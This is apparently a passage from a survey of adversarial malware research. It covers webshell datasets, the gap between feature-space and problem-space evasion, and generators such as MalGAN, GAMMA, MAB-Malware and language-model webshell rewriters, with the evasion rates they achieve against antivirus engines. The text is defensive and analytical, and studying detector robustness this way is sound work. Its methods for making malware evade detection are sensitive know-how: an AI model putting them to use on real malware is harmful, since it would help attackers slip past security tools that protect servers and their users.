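The best data are probably private. The cloud company that Gao and colleagues worked with scans far more PHP than any public set contains, but the scripts belong to its customers. According to Ma and colleagues, researchers usually test detectors on private sets of a few hundred webshells or fewer, with obvious malicious features. The webshells in public sets are not much harder to detect. VirusTotal caught roughly 88% of Ma and colleagues' cleaned collection, counting a file as detected only if about 13 engines flagged it. Le adds that public sets lack the heavily disguised webshells that skilled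 groups use in long, targeted intrusions. Le had a small number of these from incident work.

Benign files get less attention than webshells, although they determine how many false alarms an administrator should expect. Webshells make up 46% of FWOID, far more than on any normal server. A tester can correct for that ratio with the precision formula, but only if the false positive rate is accurate, and measuring it accurately takes many benign files. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* benign files, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a tenth of FWOID's benign files, about 594, that upper bound is 0.5%. Gao and colleagues attribute to industry a limit of one false positive in 10,000. Showing that a detector meets it would take about 30,000 benign files with no false alarms, and FWOID has 5,936.

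Finally, a webshell in a dataset is a working attack tool. Kim and colleagues share their dataset only by email request, for security and legal reasons. Withholding a ten-year-old webshell protects few people when hundreds of collections are open to anyone. New webshells that current products miss are more useful to attackers, but testers also need these most.

### The contrast with EMBER2024

Researchers who study other kinds of malware have much more data. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,238,315 files in six formats: three kinds of Windows program, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. It contains no web scripts. The files first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The training and test sets have 25,250 malicious files and as many benign ones for each of 64 weeks, so a single week has five times as many malicious files as FWOID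 has webshells.

Joyce and colleagues use the dates to train on the first 52 weeks and test on the last 12, so a detector is tested on files that appeared after its training data. The test set also has 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from the training set. A separate "challenge" set contains 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first.

The team removed near-copies with a fuzzy hash, which, unlike MD5, gives similar results for similar files. They compared files only within the same week, so a program from the last training week may have a near-copy in the first test week. This is realistic because attackers reuse files, but it means that a split by date alone does not show how well a detector handles new malware.

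The labels come from antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues used a scan made at least 30 days after each file first appeared, which gave antivirus companies time to recognise new malware. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and benign if none did. They discarded the rest, which probably makes the benchmark easier than detection in practice.

The EMBER2024 rule would work less well for webshells, because it would count a webshell as benign if no product ever recognised it. Even the best detection system that Starov and colleagues tried missed 25% of their samples, and most of the generated webshells in Ding's experiment evaded VirusTotal. A webshell benchmark would need experts to examine at least the doubtful files.

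EMBER2024 also does not include the malware files themselves. Joyce and colleagues publish hashes, labels and feature vectors, along with code that downloads the original files for anyone with suitable VirusTotal access. The vectors are enough to train a classifier, but not to alter a file and check that it still runs, or to compare source text with trees and graphs.

### What synthetic samples can add

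Researchers can generate samples to fill gaps in a dataset. Ding's 2025 paper sorts webshells into seven groups by type of obfuscation, including one for scripts with none. The groups were very uneven, so Ding balanced them at roughly 330 samples each. With uneven groups, a detector could reach 95% overall recall while missing every sample of a rare type. Researchers can also generate matched pairs. In a 2026 experiment, Ding used one language model to remove the harmful behaviour from webshells while keeping their obfuscation, and another to check the result. A detector that flags both members of a pair is probably reacting to the obfuscation.

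But generated samples are not evidence of which techniques attackers use or how often they use them. A model trained on public webshells learns the collections' bias towards older scripts. Results on generated files may also be a poor guide to results on other files. After Pang and colleagues trained detectors against their generator, average accuracy rose by 86.71% on generated webshells but by only 7.50% on a set meant to imitate real-world obfuscation. The detectors may have had less room to improve on the second set, but the first figure alone would still greatly overstate the improvement to expect on other files.

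Quality checks can make generated data less informative. Han discarded generated records that differed too much from real ones in the same family. This keeps labels plausible but removes the unusual variants that would test a classifier hardest. Han's "new" families blend the behaviour of existing ones. Because the language model wrote lists of function calls instead of scripts, there may be no webshell that would produce them.

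Many generated scripts do not work as webshells. Ma and colleagues produced 3,273 samples with three language models, and only about 42% kept their malicious function. Adding the rest to a dataset as webshells would mislabel broken files.

Real intrusions also leave evidence that a script alone does not contain. Flare describes a webshell whose main payload sits in the server's session memory, so a copy of the file would not include it. Honeypots can record how an attacker installs and uses a webshell, but Ding's 2025 paper notes that they capture few samples, mostly aimed at the software they imitate, and that skilled attackers can avoid them.

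### What a sound benchmark would contain

A better benchmark would start with webshells in several programming languages from real incidents and honeypots, and record when someone first observed each one. A GitHub upload date is a poor substitute because a collector may add a webshell years after attackers began using it. With reliable dates, researchers could train detectors on older files and test them on newer ones, as Joyce and colleagues do.

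Family labels would let researchers test a detector on webshell families it did not see during training. Names alone are not enough to separate the families, because related webshells can have different names. Starov and colleagues found that someone had added a feature to the c99 webshell and renamed it c999, and that some of c99's code also appears in the Fx29 family. Dataset builders should therefore group files by shared code, after decoding them where possible, and keep each group and any variants generated from it on the same side of the training/test split. If they publish the groups, other researchers can use the same split.

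Every file, benign or malicious, should have a label for its type of obfuscation. Testers could then report recall and the false positive rate for each type, and report results on real and generated samples separately. The test set should have at least 30,000 benign files, including those most likely to cause false alarms, such as commercial software with obfuscated code, administration tools, and plugins that accept input and run commands.

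A dataset would need far more webshells than FWOID's 5,001 to measure recall reliably for each combination of family and obfuscation type. If those 5,001 were spread evenly over 78 families and seven types of obfuscation, each combination would have about nine, and a single missed file would lower the measured recall for that combination by 11 percentage points.

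## Why changing a detector's input features is not the same as changing a program

EMBER2024 contains feature vectors but not the malware they describe. A researcher can search for a change to a malicious file's vector that makes a detector label it benign, but there may be no program that produces the changed vector. This search takes place in feature space. An attacker has to work with real files, in what is called problem space, and an altered file must still run. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally describes how the two spaces are related, and much of the later research uses its terms.

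### From a file to a vector and back

A feature mapping φ turns a file *z* into a vector *x* = φ(*z*). The classifier gives *x* a score *h* for each class and picks the class with the highest score. With only two classes, the tester's objective is to minimise

*f*(*x*) = *h*<sub>malicious</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>benign</sub>(*x*),

and the detector labels the file benign when *f*(*x*) is below zero. If the detector has a single score *s* and a threshold *t*, *f*(*x*) is simply *s*(*x*) − *t*. A tester who wants a margin can require *f*(*x*) to be below −κ for some positive κ.

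A feature-space attack searches for a change δ that makes *f*(*x* + δ) as low as possible, within a set of limits Ω on how features may change. For example, a feature may be allowed to rise but not fall. The search is easy when the detector is a neural network, because the gradient of *f* shows which features to change and in which direction.

The tester then needs a file whose vector is *x* + δ. Researchers call finding this file the inverse feature-mapping problem, and for malware it usually has no exact solution. Many files can share one vector, just as shuffled copies of a script share one entropy value. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of detectors that examine a program's behaviour, points out that other vectors belong to no file. For example, no script can have zero entropy and also call 20 functions, because zero entropy means that the file repeats a single character.

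Image classifiers have no exact inverse either, but their features vary smoothly with the pixels, so a tester can use the gradient to work out how to change the image. Extracting features from a program involves steps such as parsing and counting, which have no gradient. A tester may therefore know that a feature should increase without knowing what code would increase it.

*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu et al., 2021) distinguishes an adversarial feature vector from adversarial malware. There may be no file whose features match the vector. Or the tester may build a file close to the intended one, but its features differ slightly from the vector and the detector still flags it.

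### Side-effect features

A detector can still flag a modified program even when changing the input features alone would evade detection. Suppose a detector counts three things in each file, *a*, *b* and *c*, and flags the file if 3*a* + *b* − 2*c* is at least 2. A malicious file with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 scores 4. Raising only *c* to 2 lowers the score to 0, so the file would evade detection. But suppose that in a real program each unit of *c* also raises *b* by 1, perhaps because the added code has to load a library. Then *b* rises to 3, the score is 2, and the detector still flags the file.

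| Value of *c* | Score on paper | Score of the real file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (flagged) | 4 (flagged) |
| 1 | 2 (flagged) | 3 (flagged) |
| 2 | 0 (evades) | 2 (flagged) |
| 3 | −2 (evades) | 1 (evades) |

The tester wanted the vector (1, 1, 2) and got (1, 3, 2). Pierazzi and colleagues call the difference, here (0, 2, 0), the side-effect feature vector η. The real file's features are *x* + δ + η, and *c* has to reach 3 before the file evades the detector.

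If each unit of *c* raised *b* by 2, the real score would stay at 4 no matter how much *c* the tester added. If it raised *b* by 3, the score would go up. The calculation on paper would be the same in every case, so a tester who looked only at features would conclude that the detector is easy to evade, even if this kind of change could never evade it.

Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they may also help the tester by lowering the score by chance. Aiming for a score well below the threshold leaves some margin for side effects that raise the score.

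Pierazzi and colleagues argue that side effects generally can't feasibly be calculated exactly in advance, partly because the same added code can have different effects in different programs. In their experiment, they added code from benign Android apps to malicious ones, and estimated each piece's side effects by first adding it to a nearly empty app. Scano, Soi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *DroidBreaker* (2026) and found that the estimates were much too low because they left out supporting code that the tool also had to import. One target was Drebin, an academic detector whose features record which permissions, web addresses and components an app contains. The estimated average was 5.0 changed features per app, but the actual average was 20.7. For a hardened version of Drebin, the estimate was 13.3 and the actual figure was 26.6.

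Scano and colleagues also show that the problem can sometimes be solved. They describe the available changes with a matrix *E*, in which each column lists how one change affects every feature. For a detector that adds up features with weights *w*, each entry of *w*<sup>T</sup>*E* is the effect of one change on the score. In the example above, the weights are (3, 1, −2), and the column for adding one unit of *c* is (0, 1, 1). Adding that unit therefore changes the score by 1 − 2 = −1, rather than by −2, the weight of *c* alone.

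Simple text matching was enough to fill in the matrix for Drebin. With smaller, more targeted changes, Scano and colleagues evaded Drebin by altering an average of 1.0 features per app, no more than an attack needed when it changed the feature values without changing the app. Side effects therefore depend heavily on the detector and on the changes a tester uses. A fixed matrix would work less well for a feature such as entropy, because the effect of an addition depends on everything else in the file.

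### The four constraints

A low score does not make an altered file a valid adversarial sample. Pierazzi and colleagues want testers to specify four constraints when they design a test:

- Available transformations are the changes that the tester can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means the behaviour that must stay the same, along with the tests that check it.
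- Plausibility means that the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the evasion survives any clean-up before the detector scores the file, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Each constraint can rule out an apparent success. In the example, lowering *a* to 0 would reduce the score to 1, but if *a* counts the instructions that do the harm, the resulting program would no longer be malware. The tester could instead raise *c* to 3 by adding code that never runs, but a scanner that strips out such code would recover the original file and score it 4.

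Ling and colleagues split the requirement to preserve Windows malware's behaviour into three increasingly strict conditions. An altered file must follow the Portable Executable format, run, and do the same harm as the original. A file can follow the format but crash when opened, or run normally but no longer do anything malicious.

Preprocessing deserves more attention from defenders than it usually gets, because it can be an easy fix. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack that only added declarations to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. A defender can find permissions that the app never uses and ignore them. Similarly, compiling a PHP script to opcodes removes its comments. Samples that depend on such features reveal a weakness, but developers can probably remove it without retraining the model.

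Plausibility is the hardest of the four to automate. Previous researchers often asked people to judge whether altered objects looked real. Pierazzi and colleagues instead took nearly all of their added code from real apps, which makes each piece realistic, though an analyst might still wonder why an app contains it.

### When an adversarial program can exist

Pierazzi and colleagues prove one condition that is necessary for a valid adversarial program to exist and another that is sufficient.

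The necessary condition is that a feature-space attack succeeds within the limits Ω. If an altered program *z*′ evades the detector, the difference between its feature vector and the original's, φ(*z*′) − φ(*z*), is a successful feature-space attack. A defender who can prove that no change within Ω evades the detector has therefore ruled out evasion by any real file within those limits. This makes feature-space analysis better suited to proving that a detector is robust than that it is weak.

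The proof only works if Ω allows every change the tester can make to a real program. Researchers often cap the number or size of feature changes, a habit from image recognition, where a large change would make the picture unrecognisable. A malware author has no reason to stay within such a cap. The hardened version of Drebin spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. Pierazzi and colleagues still evaded it with every app their tool could process, although the tool failed on at least a tenth of apps in every configuration. The apps that evaded the hardened version differed little in size and structure from those that evaded the original. A single piece of added code can change many features, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of an attacker's effort.

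The sufficient condition is much stronger. A feature-space attack must succeed, and for every change δ that Ω allows, the tester must know a valid way to alter the program so that its vector becomes exactly *x* + δ. The tester can then choose the best δ and make that change, one feature at a time if necessary. Image researchers come close to meeting this condition because they can set each pixel independently. People who test malware detectors seldom do, but if the condition holds for some features, they can limit the search to those.

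Most malware, like the example, meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. The tester cannot raise *c* without raising *b*, so the sufficient condition fails, yet an evading file exists at *c* = 3. If something about the program limited *c* to 2, the necessary condition would still hold, but no evading file would exist. The tester would have to build and score real files to find out whether an evading file exists.

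### MalGAN

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) introduced MalGAN, an early feature-space method that many researchers have since adapted. It draws on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. In the experiment, the detectors' input for each program was a list of only 160 features, each a one or zero recording whether the program calls a particular system function.

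The method uses three models. The target is the black-box detector. The tester knows only which features it uses and what labels it outputs. The generator is a neural network that takes a malicious program's vector *m* and some random numbers *r*, and proposes functions to add. It never removes a function, because that might break the program. The final vector has a 1 wherever *m* or the proposal has one. The black-box detector supplies no gradient for training the generator, so a third model, the substitute detector, is trained to imitate it.

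The substitute's loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

*L*<sub>*D*</sub> = −E<sub>*x*∈*B*</sub>[log(1 − *D*(*x*))] − E<sub>*x*∈*M*</sub>[log *D*(*x*)].

Here *D*(*x*) is the probability of malice that the substitute assigns to *x*, E denotes an average, and *B* and *M* are the vectors that the black-box detector labelled benign and malicious. The true labels do not appear, because the substitute has to copy the target's mistakes as well. The generator's loss is

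*L*<sub>*G*</sub> = E<sub>*m*,*r*</sub>[log *D*(*G*(*m*, *r*))],

where *G*(*m*, *r*) is the altered vector, with fractions allowed during training so that gradients can pass through. This loss falls as the substitute becomes more confident that altered malware is benign.

Training alternates between the two networks. The generator alters some malicious vectors, and the black-box detector labels them together with benign ones. The substitute is trained on those labels, and the generator is then trained against the substitute. Updating the substitute matters because altered vectors soon stop resembling ordinary programs. When Hu and Tan tried an older gradient-based method with a substitute trained only on the original data, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) detected 90.96% of the altered test vectors.

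Hu and Tan tested MalGAN against five types of classifier and a vote among all five, using about 180,000 programs, roughly 30% of them malware. The detectors caught between 92.27% and 95.64% of the unaltered malware in the test set, but between 0% and 0.19% after MalGAN altered its feature vectors. When MalGAN and the detectors were trained on separate sets of programs, the highest detection rate on altered test vectors was 2.11%.

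Retraining the detector gave only brief protection. A random forest retrained on MalGAN's output caught all of it, but after Hu and Tan retrained MalGAN against the new detector, the detection rate fell to zero again. This happened in all ten rounds they tried. They report only detection rates, so it is unclear whether the retrained forest also flagged more benign programs.

### What MalGAN's results leave open

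These evasion rates are for vectors, and Hu and Tan built no programs from those vectors. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) notes that they gave no method for turning a vector back into a Windows executable. Someone would have to add each proposed function call with suitable arguments and without changing the program's original behaviour. *L*<sub>*G*</sub> contains no penalty for long lists of additions, so the generator can propose dozens. The added code would also affect any detector that uses more than these 160 features.

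*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) applies MalGAN to PDF files and treats it as a realistic attack even without building the files, because a tester can add a feature to a PDF by adding the corresponding object. This is a reasonable defence of MalGAN, since adding features is easier than removing them and, with features this simple, many of its vectors probably correspond to possible programs. But Hu and Tan's experiment doesn't show how many do, or whether those programs would still do harm.

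Some later researchers have tried to make the vectors easier to build. The generator in *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), which also only adds features, has a loss function that penalises the total amount added, favouring a few useful additions over many marginal ones. Others start with real code. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes an established approach for Android in which researchers collect self-contained pieces of benign apps and record which features each piece contributes. Any combination the search chooses then corresponds to code that exists. Many generators avoid the inverse problem by altering a real file and scoring the result.

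Other researchers have worked only in feature space. *DMLDroid* (Doan, Tien and colleagues, 2025) lists several Android attacks derived from MalGAN, including one that alters opcode frequencies and one that alters call graphs. All the attacks in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) change feature vectors, and the paper's success rate is the share of those vectors that the classifier labels benign. Such a rate cannot be compared with an evasion rate for working files, even when the detector is the same.

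Working in feature space makes more sense when the goal is to train a detector, because a training example doesn't have to run. For malware families with only a few known samples, *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) deliberately generates feature vectors that correspond to no actual program. Rullo argues that producing working variants is slow and may not yield even one that evades the detector. In the experiments, the artificial vectors improved detection of both unseen variants and adversarial samples.

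An earlier paper, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), gives reason for caution. In its experiments, training a malware detector on feature-space samples failed to protect it from an attack that altered real files, even when the feature-space attacks had four times the original budget. The altered files and the artificial vectors had moved away from the originals in different directions, so training had not covered the regions where the files ended up. Rullo's better result may be because its vectors are not confined to the area around the detector's decision boundary, but the two studies tested different attacks.

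### Why testers cannot prove that behaviour is unchanged

Even with a real file, a tester has to show that it still does what the original did. No method can decide this for every pair of programs. Suppose a checker could always tell whether two programs behave identically. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P silently and prints a word if P finishes. The checker could then compare Q with a program R that runs forever and prints nothing. Q and R behave identically exactly when P never finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

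In particular cases, it is still possible to prove that a change preserves a program's behavior. Some testers use only changes that they believe are always safe, but these changes can have exceptions. Renaming a variable in a PHP script normally doesn't affect what the script does, but it can break a script that assembles a variable's name while running and uses that name to look the variable up.

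*AsmRAG* (2026), a study of malware detection from assembly code, defines behaviour as preserved when every trace of the original program has an equivalent among the traces of the altered one. A trace is a record of what a program does in a single run. A program can have an unlimited number of traces, so no finite set of runs can confirm that the definition is met. The definition also allows the altered program to do things the original never did.

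Pierazzi and colleagues settle for a testable definition, under which two programs are equivalent with respect to a set of tests if they give the same result on every test in the set. Ling and colleagues likewise consider proof almost impossible for Windows malware and accept a comparison of how the original and altered files behave in an isolated environment. Either method can miss damage to code that the tests don't run. If no test sends a webshell's password, for example, the tester won't find out that the alteration has destroyed everything behind the password check.

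Scano and colleagues repaired the code from the Android experiment and found how much the choice of test matters. After one repair, all 100 altered apps installed, but none of the 50 that the researchers ran got past start-up. After another repair, all 50 ran without crashing, but only 32 passed a test comparing their calls to Android's built-in functions with those of the original apps (the figure is 32 in the paper's table but 38 in its text). All of these apps evaded the detector, so the same generator's survival rate would be 100% if the test were installation and 64% if it were unchanged behaviour.

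## How generative models and search algorithms produce test samples

Unlike MalGAN, most generators for Windows malware and webshells produce files that a tester can run. These generators differ mainly in how they choose changes and what feedback they use. Some learn from a detector's output, and the best test of that learning is whether it works better than choosing changes at random.

### The generation loop

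A typical generator creates a variant of the file, checks that it is still valid, submits it to the detector, and uses the result to choose the next variant. It repeats these steps until the detector labels a variant benign or the generator runs out of attempts.

*MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) requires the altered file to behave exactly as the original did. No method can confirm this for every program, so generators rely on weaker checks. Some make only changes that should be harmless, such as adding content that never runs. Others run each variant in an isolated environment, which is slow if done every round. AMG, the generator introduced in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, relies on earlier tests in which each kind of change was tried on 100 benign programs. This saves time but can't reveal failures that occur only when changes are combined.

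The detector may return a score or only a label. Suppose a file scores 0.25 above the threshold, and each of three changes would lower its score by 0.1. The generator can use the score to measure the effect of each change, but the label stays the same until all three have been made. Some webshell generators don't query a detector while producing samples, and researchers use one only to evaluate the results.

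### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, discards the worst, and combines and alters the rest to make new ones. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) uses one in GAMMA, a generator that adds content from benign programs to malware. The added content never runs, so the program's behaviour should stay the same.

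A candidate is a list of numbers *s*, each between 0 and 1, giving the fraction of each available piece of benign content to add. GAMMA tries to minimise

*F*(*s*) = *f*(*x* ⊕ *s*) + λ*C*(*s*),

where *x* ⊕ *s* is the altered file, *f* is the detector's score, *C* is the amount of added content, and λ sets how heavily size counts against a candidate. Without the second term, the algorithm could keep adding content, and the file's size alone might give it away.

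Suppose three pieces of content are 10, 20 and 30 kilobytes long, and λ is 0.01 per kilobyte. Candidate (0.4, 0, 0.9) adds 31 kilobytes and lowers the detector's score to 0.25, so *F* is 0.25 + 0.01 × 31 = 0.56. Candidate (0, 0.7, 0.1) adds 17 kilobytes and gets a score of 0.45, so *F* is 0.62. Crossover takes the first number from the first candidate and the rest from the second, giving (0.4, 0.7, 0.1), which adds 21 kilobytes. If the detector scores this file at 0.30, *F* is 0.51. The new candidate is better than both parents because its *F* is lower, although the first parent had a lower detector score. Mutation then changes a few numbers at random, which lets the search reach combinations that neither parent contained.

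Each new candidate requires a query, so Demetrio and colleagues cap the number of queries. When the detector returns only labels, GAMMA sets *f* to zero for a benign label and infinity for a malicious one. At first, it can do little more than try candidates until one evades detection. It then tries to reduce the added content.

Demetrio and colleagues made samples against academic detectors and found that these evaded more than 12 commercial engines on average. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, give the underlying numbers for one version of GAMMA, which reduced the average number of VirusTotal engines flagging a file from 46.56 to 34.50. Most of the engines that recognised the original therefore still recognised the altered file.

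### Reinforcement learning

GAMMA starts a new search for every file, whereas reinforcement learning aims to produce a policy, a rule for choosing changes that also works on files outside the training set. A program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase its rewards.

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced gym-malware, which many later generators build on. It treats evasion as a game in which an agent makes up to ten changes to a malware file. Before each change, the agent receives a feature vector describing the current file. It then chooses a kind of change and gets a reward only if the detector labels the result benign. In training on a general malware collection, only 2,085 of 50,000 changes produced an evasive file.

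The researchers then tested the agent against a decision-tree classifier with a false positive rate of about 1%. They used 200 new files from each of four malware collections, excluding any that the classifier already missed.

| Collection | Trained agent | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| General malware | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a virus family | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, an adware family | 19% | 18% |

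The agent's average advantage was 1.5 percentage points, which Košťál and Jureček round up to about 2. With 200 files per collection, one point is two files, and even the three-point gap for ransomware could easily be due to chance. The agent also had help it wouldn't normally have, because its description of each file used the same features as the target detector.

On VirusTotal, the median number of engines flagging the general malware fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after the agent's changes, and to 16 after random changes. Random changes caused the larger drop in two of the four collections, and the agent's changes did in the other two. Anderson and colleagues concluded that many engines were susceptible to changes in a file whether or not an agent had chosen them.

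### Rewarding only the changes that mattered

Song and colleagues ran gym-malware themselves and got nearly the same evasion rate with learning as without. They attribute this to how gym-malware frames the problem. Ten kinds of change over ten moves give ten billion possible sequences, and the agent can try only a tiny fraction of them. When a sequence succeeds, every change in it gets credit, though usually only one or two were needed. The agent also chooses only the kind of change. The content is random, so content that worked on one file is not saved for the next.

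The generator MAB-Malware treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Each "machine" is one change together with its content. The generator ignores the order of changes, so it only has to estimate how often each machine succeeds. It models each machine's success probability with a Beta(α, β) distribution, starting with α = 1 and β = 1, then adding 1 to α after a success and 1 to β after a failure. To choose its next change, it draws a random number from each machine's distribution and picks the machine with the highest number.

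This rule, called Thompson sampling, balances changes that have worked against changes that the generator has rarely tried. A machine with 3 successes and 9 failures has α = 4 and β = 10, and its draws average 4/14, or about 0.29. Draws from an untried machine are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its draw is higher than the first machine's about 71% of the time. If the new machine keeps failing, its draws shrink and the generator goes back to the first one.

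Once a sample evades the detector, MAB-Malware removes its changes one at a time and retests it after each removal. It rewards only the changes needed for evasion and counts the rest as failures. This also helps defenders, because a sample with one remaining change shows fairly directly which file property the detector depended on.

In tests on 5,000 malware files, MAB-Malware evaded the EMBER classifier, a standard academic detector, 74.4% of the time and MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, 97.7% of the time. GAMMA, receiving only labels, reached 50.0% and 63.6% respectively. Because the generators also make different kinds of change, Song and colleagues tested their own set of changes with other ways of choosing among them. MAB-Malware's bandit method did far better than random choice against both detectors, while a more elaborate tree search barely improved on it.

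The gain was smaller against commercial engines. MAB-Malware beat random choice by 8 to 9 percentage points on two of the three engines tested. On the third, it found evasive samples sooner, but random choice had found almost as many by the end.

### When random choice does better

AMG also uses reinforcement learning and receives only labels. Unlike gym-malware, it represents files with features that none of the target detectors use. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* compares three learning algorithms with random choice on 2,000 malware files. The best algorithm evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time, compared with 36.88% for random choice, so training clearly improved the agent's choices.

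Much of what the agent learned was specific to the files and the detector used in its development. The winning version had an evasion rate of 90.38% on the 1,000 files used to choose among versions, but 53.84% on new files. The researchers suspect overfitting. They then tested other detectors on samples made against EMBER.

| Target | AMG's trained agent | Random choice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
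| EMBER | 53.84% | 36.88% | +16.96 |
| MalConv | 11.41% | 7.65% | +3.76 |
| Eight commercial engines, average | 2.31% | 11.65% | −9.34 |

Random choice beat the trained agent on all eight commercial engines, and also beat MAB-Malware, whose samples averaged 2.61%. The researchers conclude that EMBER is a poor substitute for a commercial engine. Random choice may have done better because the trained agent favors changes that lower EMBER's score, while random choice continues to use the full range of changes and sometimes breaks a pattern that a commercial engine uses for detection. Random samples may also have been altered more, since the generator kept making changes until the sample evaded EMBER or the generator reached its limit.

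Song and colleagues report evasion rates of 32% to 48% for MAB-Malware against commercial engines, while the AMG researchers report 2.61%. Much of the gap probably comes from feedback, because Song and colleagues let the generator query each engine directly, while the AMG researchers tested samples that had been made against EMBER. The engines and malware also differed. Studies that report an evasion rate should therefore state which detector guided the search.

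Rankings of generators also vary between studies. Gym-malware came last in Song and colleagues' comparison but first in *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023), with an average evasion rate of 44.11% against antivirus products. Applying it twice raised the rate to 58.35%. Some of this success may come from damaged files, because in the AMG tests two of the types of change gym-malware makes left fewer than one in ten benign programs working properly.

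### What the 2026 measurements add

Košťál and Jureček ran five Windows generators, including GAMMA, MAB-Malware and AMG, in six configurations to build a public dataset of adversarial malware. One part has 44,347 samples labelled by family and the other has 33,596 labelled by type. Of the files that EMBER originally flagged, 98.35% in the first part and 92.20% in the second evaded it after being altered.

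These rates combine results from different generators. For each file, the researchers usually kept the available output with the lowest EMBER score, provided it hadn't grown too much. EMBER is also an easy target by now, since it flagged only 42.1% of the unaltered family-labelled malware. The newer EMBER2024 classifier flagged 97.6% of the same files, and generators aimed at it had a relatively low success rate. Most of the ten leading antivirus products the researchers singled out also resisted evasion well, though some other engines on VirusTotal were easy to evade.

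Generators guided by EMBER transferred less well to commercial engines than those guided by other classifiers. The researchers ran AMG in its random mode, partly because that mode had a better record against commercial products.

The strongest published result for a learned policy comes from MalwareTotal, another generator in the set. According to Košťál and Jureček, its developers reported evading two commercial products 92.63% and 98.52% of the time, compared with 17.33% and 14.93% for GAMMA. But in the 2026 dataset, MalwareTotal's samples could not consistently evade most leading products. This test did not replicate the original, because the researchers had to replace one of MalwareTotal's components and retrain it, and they targeted academic classifiers.

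Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered programs still worked. They did find that one generator returned the same output for different input files 2,475 times and returned the input file unaltered 502 times. They removed these outputs before publishing the dataset, because an unaltered file that a detector already missed would have counted as evasive.

### Webshell generators

Generators of Windows malware samples usually choose from a fixed list of changes, because small errors can stop a compiled program from running. A webshell is source code, so a language model can rewrite all of it. Rewriting allows much more variety but makes it harder to predict whether the result will work.

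CWSOGG, the oldest of the three main webshell generators, uses a genetic algorithm rather than a language model. The algorithm combines preset kinds of obfuscation, using feedback from the detector being trained. The generator and detector take turns improving, as in a generative adversarial network. Pang and colleagues built CWSOGG to strengthen detectors and tried it with four types of neural network as the detector.

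Ma and colleagues designed Hybrid Prompt in 2024 to produce harder test samples with general-purpose language models. A model rewrites a webshell in steps, writing several candidates at each step and voting on which to keep. These votes are the only feedback, and they reflect how confusing the code looks to the model and how closely it follows the examples provided. Three models produced 1,091 samples each, and Ma and colleagues used detectors only afterwards.

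The votes appear to help. With GPT-3.5, removing them lowered the evasion rate on VirusTotal from 74.65% to 65.24% and the survival rate from 40.93% to 30.67%. Halving the number of rewriting steps lowered the evasion rate to 59.82% but left the survival rate almost unchanged at 41.02%. In this test, the later steps made samples harder to detect without breaking many more of them.

Ding created RAWG in 2025 for red-teaming, or testing defences by imitating an attacker. Ding first trained an open model on 1,225 webshells, then used reinforcement learning with another 1,000 samples. The reward came from a second model, trained on pairs of webshells and benign scripts to score the webshell higher. Ding used VirusTotal only in the final evaluation.

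Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the evasion rate from 80.5% to 85.7% and the survival rate from 42.7% to 50.9%. The gain in evasion is odd because the reward is based on telling webshells from benign scripts, which detectors are also trained to do. It may be because many of the training webshells were heavily obfuscated, so the reward favoured obfuscation along with their other shared features, but Ding didn't test this.

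| Generator | Model | Evasion rate on VirusTotal | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (collection before rewriting) | – | 12.32% | 100% |
| CWSOGG | genetic algorithm | 23.27% | 100% |
| Hybrid Prompt | Code Llama 34B | 63.58% | 30.21% |
| Hybrid Prompt | GPT-3.5 | 74.65% | 40.93% |
| Hybrid Prompt | GPT-4 | 88.61% | 54.98% |
| RAWG | Qwen2.5-14B | 63.5% | 40.6% |
| RAWG | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 78.2% | 47.2% |
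| RAWG | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 85.7% | 50.9% |

The figures in the first five rows come from Ma and colleagues. CWSOGG's evasion rate is only 11 percentage points above the original collection's, but all its samples kept their function. The language models' samples evaded detection far more often, but roughly half or more of them were broken. A broken script can count as evasive, so the evasion rates alone overstate how many useful test samples these generators produce.

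Within each method, the model with the highest evasion rate also had the highest survival rate, which suggests that better coding ability helps with both. The choice of method seems to matter less when the model is capable. In Ding's tests, Hybrid Prompt with GPT-4o reached 82.4% evasion and 45.3% survival, only slightly below RAWG's best results.

### Rewriting the source code of Windows malware

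Language models can also rewrite compiled malware if its source code is available. *LLMalMorph* (2025) tested this on ten Windows programs with public source code. An open model with 22 billion parameters rewrote one function at a time, without guidance from a detector, and a researcher corrected the compilation errors.

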